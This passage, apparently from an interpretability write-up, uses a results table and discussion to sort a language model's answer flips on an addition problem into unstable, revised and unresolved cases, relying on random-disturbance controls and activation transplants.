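| Flips under 20 random disturbances of similar effect | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip rate at this margin in the random control | 45% | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Top token on the next three passes | "63", "73", "63" | "63", "63", "63" | "73", "73", "73" |
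| Answer after the transplant | "63" | "63" | "83" |
| Is the new top token correct? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does a rule built on other sums predict such flips better than the margin does? | No | No | Yes |
| Verdict | Unstable | Unstable | Revised |

The near-tie swap produces the correct answer only by luck, since random disturbances also produce it almost half of the time and the next pass reverses the swap. The random control and the margin are enough to establish this, so a transplant is unnecessary.

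The deep winner that reverts is a different kind of instability. Random disturbances don't reproduce it, so the extra pass had a specific effect. But "71" disappears immediately and never affects the final answer, so the answer wasn't revised. The extra pass may have briefly moved the model toward a real alternative answer, or it may have put the model into an unfamiliar state. We can't tell which from these tests.

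For the deep winner that persists, the transplant is the decisive evidence. The altered problem's state produces "83", so it contains the result of the addition and doesn't just push the model away from "63". As a control, a state from an unrelated sum with the same answer, such as 50 + 33, should be less effective at producing "83". If it works equally well, the altered problem's state may contain only the final number, and the test no longer shows that the model worked through the carried digit.

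A deep winner can also persist but fail the transplant, perhaps because the experimenter copied the wrong layer or too few positions. The cause of the flip is then unknown, so the answer is better classed as unresolved than as unstable or revised.
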